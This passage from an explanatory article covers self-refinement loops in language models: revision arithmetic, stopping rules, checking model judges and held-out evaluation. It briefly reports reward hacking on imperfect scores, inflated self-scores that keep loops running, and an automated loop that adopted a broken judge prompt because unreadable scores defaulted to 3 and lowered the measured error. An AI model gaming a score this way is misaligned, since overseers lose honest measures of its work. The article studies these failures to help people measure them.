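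| The one the model is most confident about | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best, chosen with the correct answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The original model scored 79.6% in a single attempt. Using the correct answer to choose the best box appears to add 2.4 points, but every rule a user could apply without knowing the answer did worse than stopping at the first box. An earlier version of the paper reported only the best-box figures and concluded that the method worked, while the new version uses the same boxes and concludes that it does not.

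This failure occurred because the model's confidence in its boxes correlated only weakly with their accuracy (about 0.22), so it couldn't pick out the good ones. Inflated self-scores don't explain it, since the model's average confidence was only about 0.40 even though most of the boxes were right. Removing the bias from self-scores would not help a loop whose scores rank the drafts this badly.

To prevent such misleading gains, Tripathy and Krishnan propose reporting three accuracies: that of the first attempt, that of the best rule that works without the answer, and that of the best box chosen with the answer. The researchers should fix the list of rules in advance. Two differences then summarise the result:

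$$\text{usable gain} = \text{best iterating rule} - \text{first attempt}$$

$$\text{unreachable gain} = \text{best with the answer} - \text{best usable rule}$$

In the second formula, keeping the first attempt counts as a usable rule. For the model trained on corrections, the unreachable gain is 82.0 − 79.6 = 2.4 points, which is the entire apparent improvement. The paper reports usable gains of −11.1 and −3.8 points for the two versions, but these figures leave out the confidence rule. Including it changes them to −7.3 and −3.2, which are still losses.

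The study covers one small model and two corrections per image, so other loops may do better. The protocol applies to any of them, including translation loops, where the comparison should also include the first draft.

### Why a good first draft is hard to improve

A model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a simple formula. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it breaks, then

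$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Revision helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+h)$. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers but broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones. At those rates, revision helps only when accuracy is below about 87%, and the model started at 89%.

Across 29 open models, one round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. Even when revision raises overall accuracy, it can make many right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics, but 19.1% of its right answers became wrong.

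Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on the causal questions, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records don't establish that every test was independent of the tuning. They still show why a selective rule should be compared with both never revising and always revising.

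*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to repeated rounds and warns that quality can peak and then decline. If $r$ and $h$ stayed constant and were both fairly small, accuracy would move towards $r/(r+h)$ without peaking. A peak becomes likely when the model fixes the easy errors first, because later rounds then have fewer fixable errors but just as many right answers to break.

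### Common stopping rules

Many loops run for a fixed number of rounds. Others stop when the model finds nothing left to improve, but most models in *RefineBench* stopped while many answers were still incomplete.

Another option is to stop when the text settles. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes ending the loop once the meaning has barely changed for several rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for changes in the text, optionally combined with a stable word count. These rules save money by avoiding rounds that do nothing, but they measure stability rather than quality. GPT-4's translation about the diabetic mice, for example, kept the same wrong meaning from the first draft onwards.

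Deciding when to stop is much easier when a program can score each draft. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models revise code for 50 tasks over ten rounds. Tests checked whether the code worked and how much time and memory it used, and the loop kept the best version so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. The researchers derived a rule that stops when the expected gain from another round is less than its cost. This rule was more cost-efficient than the earlier stopping rules they tested.

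That calculation needs a trustworthy score. With a self-score, the expected gain would include the model's growing leniency, and the loop would continue partly because of it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The self-scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these is happening.

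### Checking a model judge first

For translations and essays, the most practical outside score may come from another model. Its agreement with people then needs to be checked on items that were not used to write its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that scored code quality from 1 to 5, using a prompt tuned on 15 directories that senior engineers had scored. The model's scores matched the engineers' exactly 80% of the time on those 15 directories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54.

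If the 54 included the tuning directories and the judge still matched 80% of those, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. However, people had scored only the original 15. A model adjusted to match the engineers had labelled the rest, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The result is a reason to be cautious about tuning sets, but it is a poor estimate of how well the judge agrees with people.

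When the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score, agreement on the 54 directories rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Four attempts at rewording the criteria had brought no improvement. The gain amounts to five directories in a single run, but requiring reasons first would be easy to test in a refinement critic.

Wahi also describes a failure in the scoring program. In an early prototype, a loop that was rewriting the judge's prompt deleted the scoring criteria. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the program recorded a 3 for each score it couldn't read. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. Unreadable scores should therefore be counted as missing instead of replaced with a default.

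### Choosing the stopping round

If a reliable program can check every draft during normal use, it should decide which draft to keep. Otherwise, the practical approach is to measure the loop on a sample and then apply the same stopping round to new items:

1. Set aside two groups of items that resemble the ones the loop will handle, one for choosing the round and one for confirming it.
2. Run the loop on the first group for more rounds than seem necessary. Keep every draft, and log its self-score and outside score in each round, including round 0.
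3. Choose the round with the highest average outside score. If an earlier round is almost as good, the saving may justify choosing it instead.
4. Run the loop on the second group, stop at the chosen round, and compare the result with the first drafts.

Here is an invented example with 60 items and scores out of 10. Each row describes the draft that the loop would return if it stopped there:

| Round (invented data) | Average self-score | Average outside score | Self-bias |
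|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

The self-scores rise in every round, so someone who looked only at them would run all five. The outside score peaks in round 2, at 0.9 points above the first draft. By round 5 only 0.3 points of that gain remain, and self-bias has grown by 2.1 points.

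Round 2 is the natural choice, but its 0.3-point lead over round 1 is uncertain. If the item-by-item differences between the two rounds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. A user might reasonably stop after the first round if each round is expensive.

The gain of 0.9 points is probably a little too high, because round 2 was the best of six rounds on these items. Suppose that on 100 fresh items the first drafts average 6.1 and the round 2 drafts 6.7. If the per-item changes have a standard deviation of 1.8, the paired confidence interval around the gain of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. The loop is worth using, and 0.6 is the gain to report. If the interval had included zero, the first draft would have been the safer default.

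The second group must not influence any earlier decision. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) applies this principle to software agents that control simulated robots. The agents practised 22 tasks for 15 rounds, using five starting positions per task to decide which changes to keep. The researchers waited until the run had ended to test the saved version from each round on ten other starting positions per task, or 220 trials per round. These results give a fair picture of progress, but if the researchers had used them to pick the best round, they would have needed a third set of positions to measure its performance without bias.

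Very small held-out sets give unreliable pass rates. Wahi mostly had four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. When outside scores are scarce, it's better to compare only rounds 0, 1 and 2 on many items than to follow a few items for ten rounds.

The same sample can be used to test more flexible rules, such as stopping once the self-score reaches 9 or revising only when the first self-score is low. Stopping at a fixed round means easy and hard items get the same number of revisions, so a flexible rule could do better if self-scores distinguish good drafts from bad ones within a round. But testing more rules makes it more likely that one does well by chance, so confirming the result on fresh items becomes more important.

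The choice also depends on the model, prompt, acceptance rule and type of item. A stronger model may already be too accurate for revision to help, and a new prompt for the critic can change how many correct answers the loop makes wrong. After such a change, the old stopping round is a guess until someone repeats the measurement.
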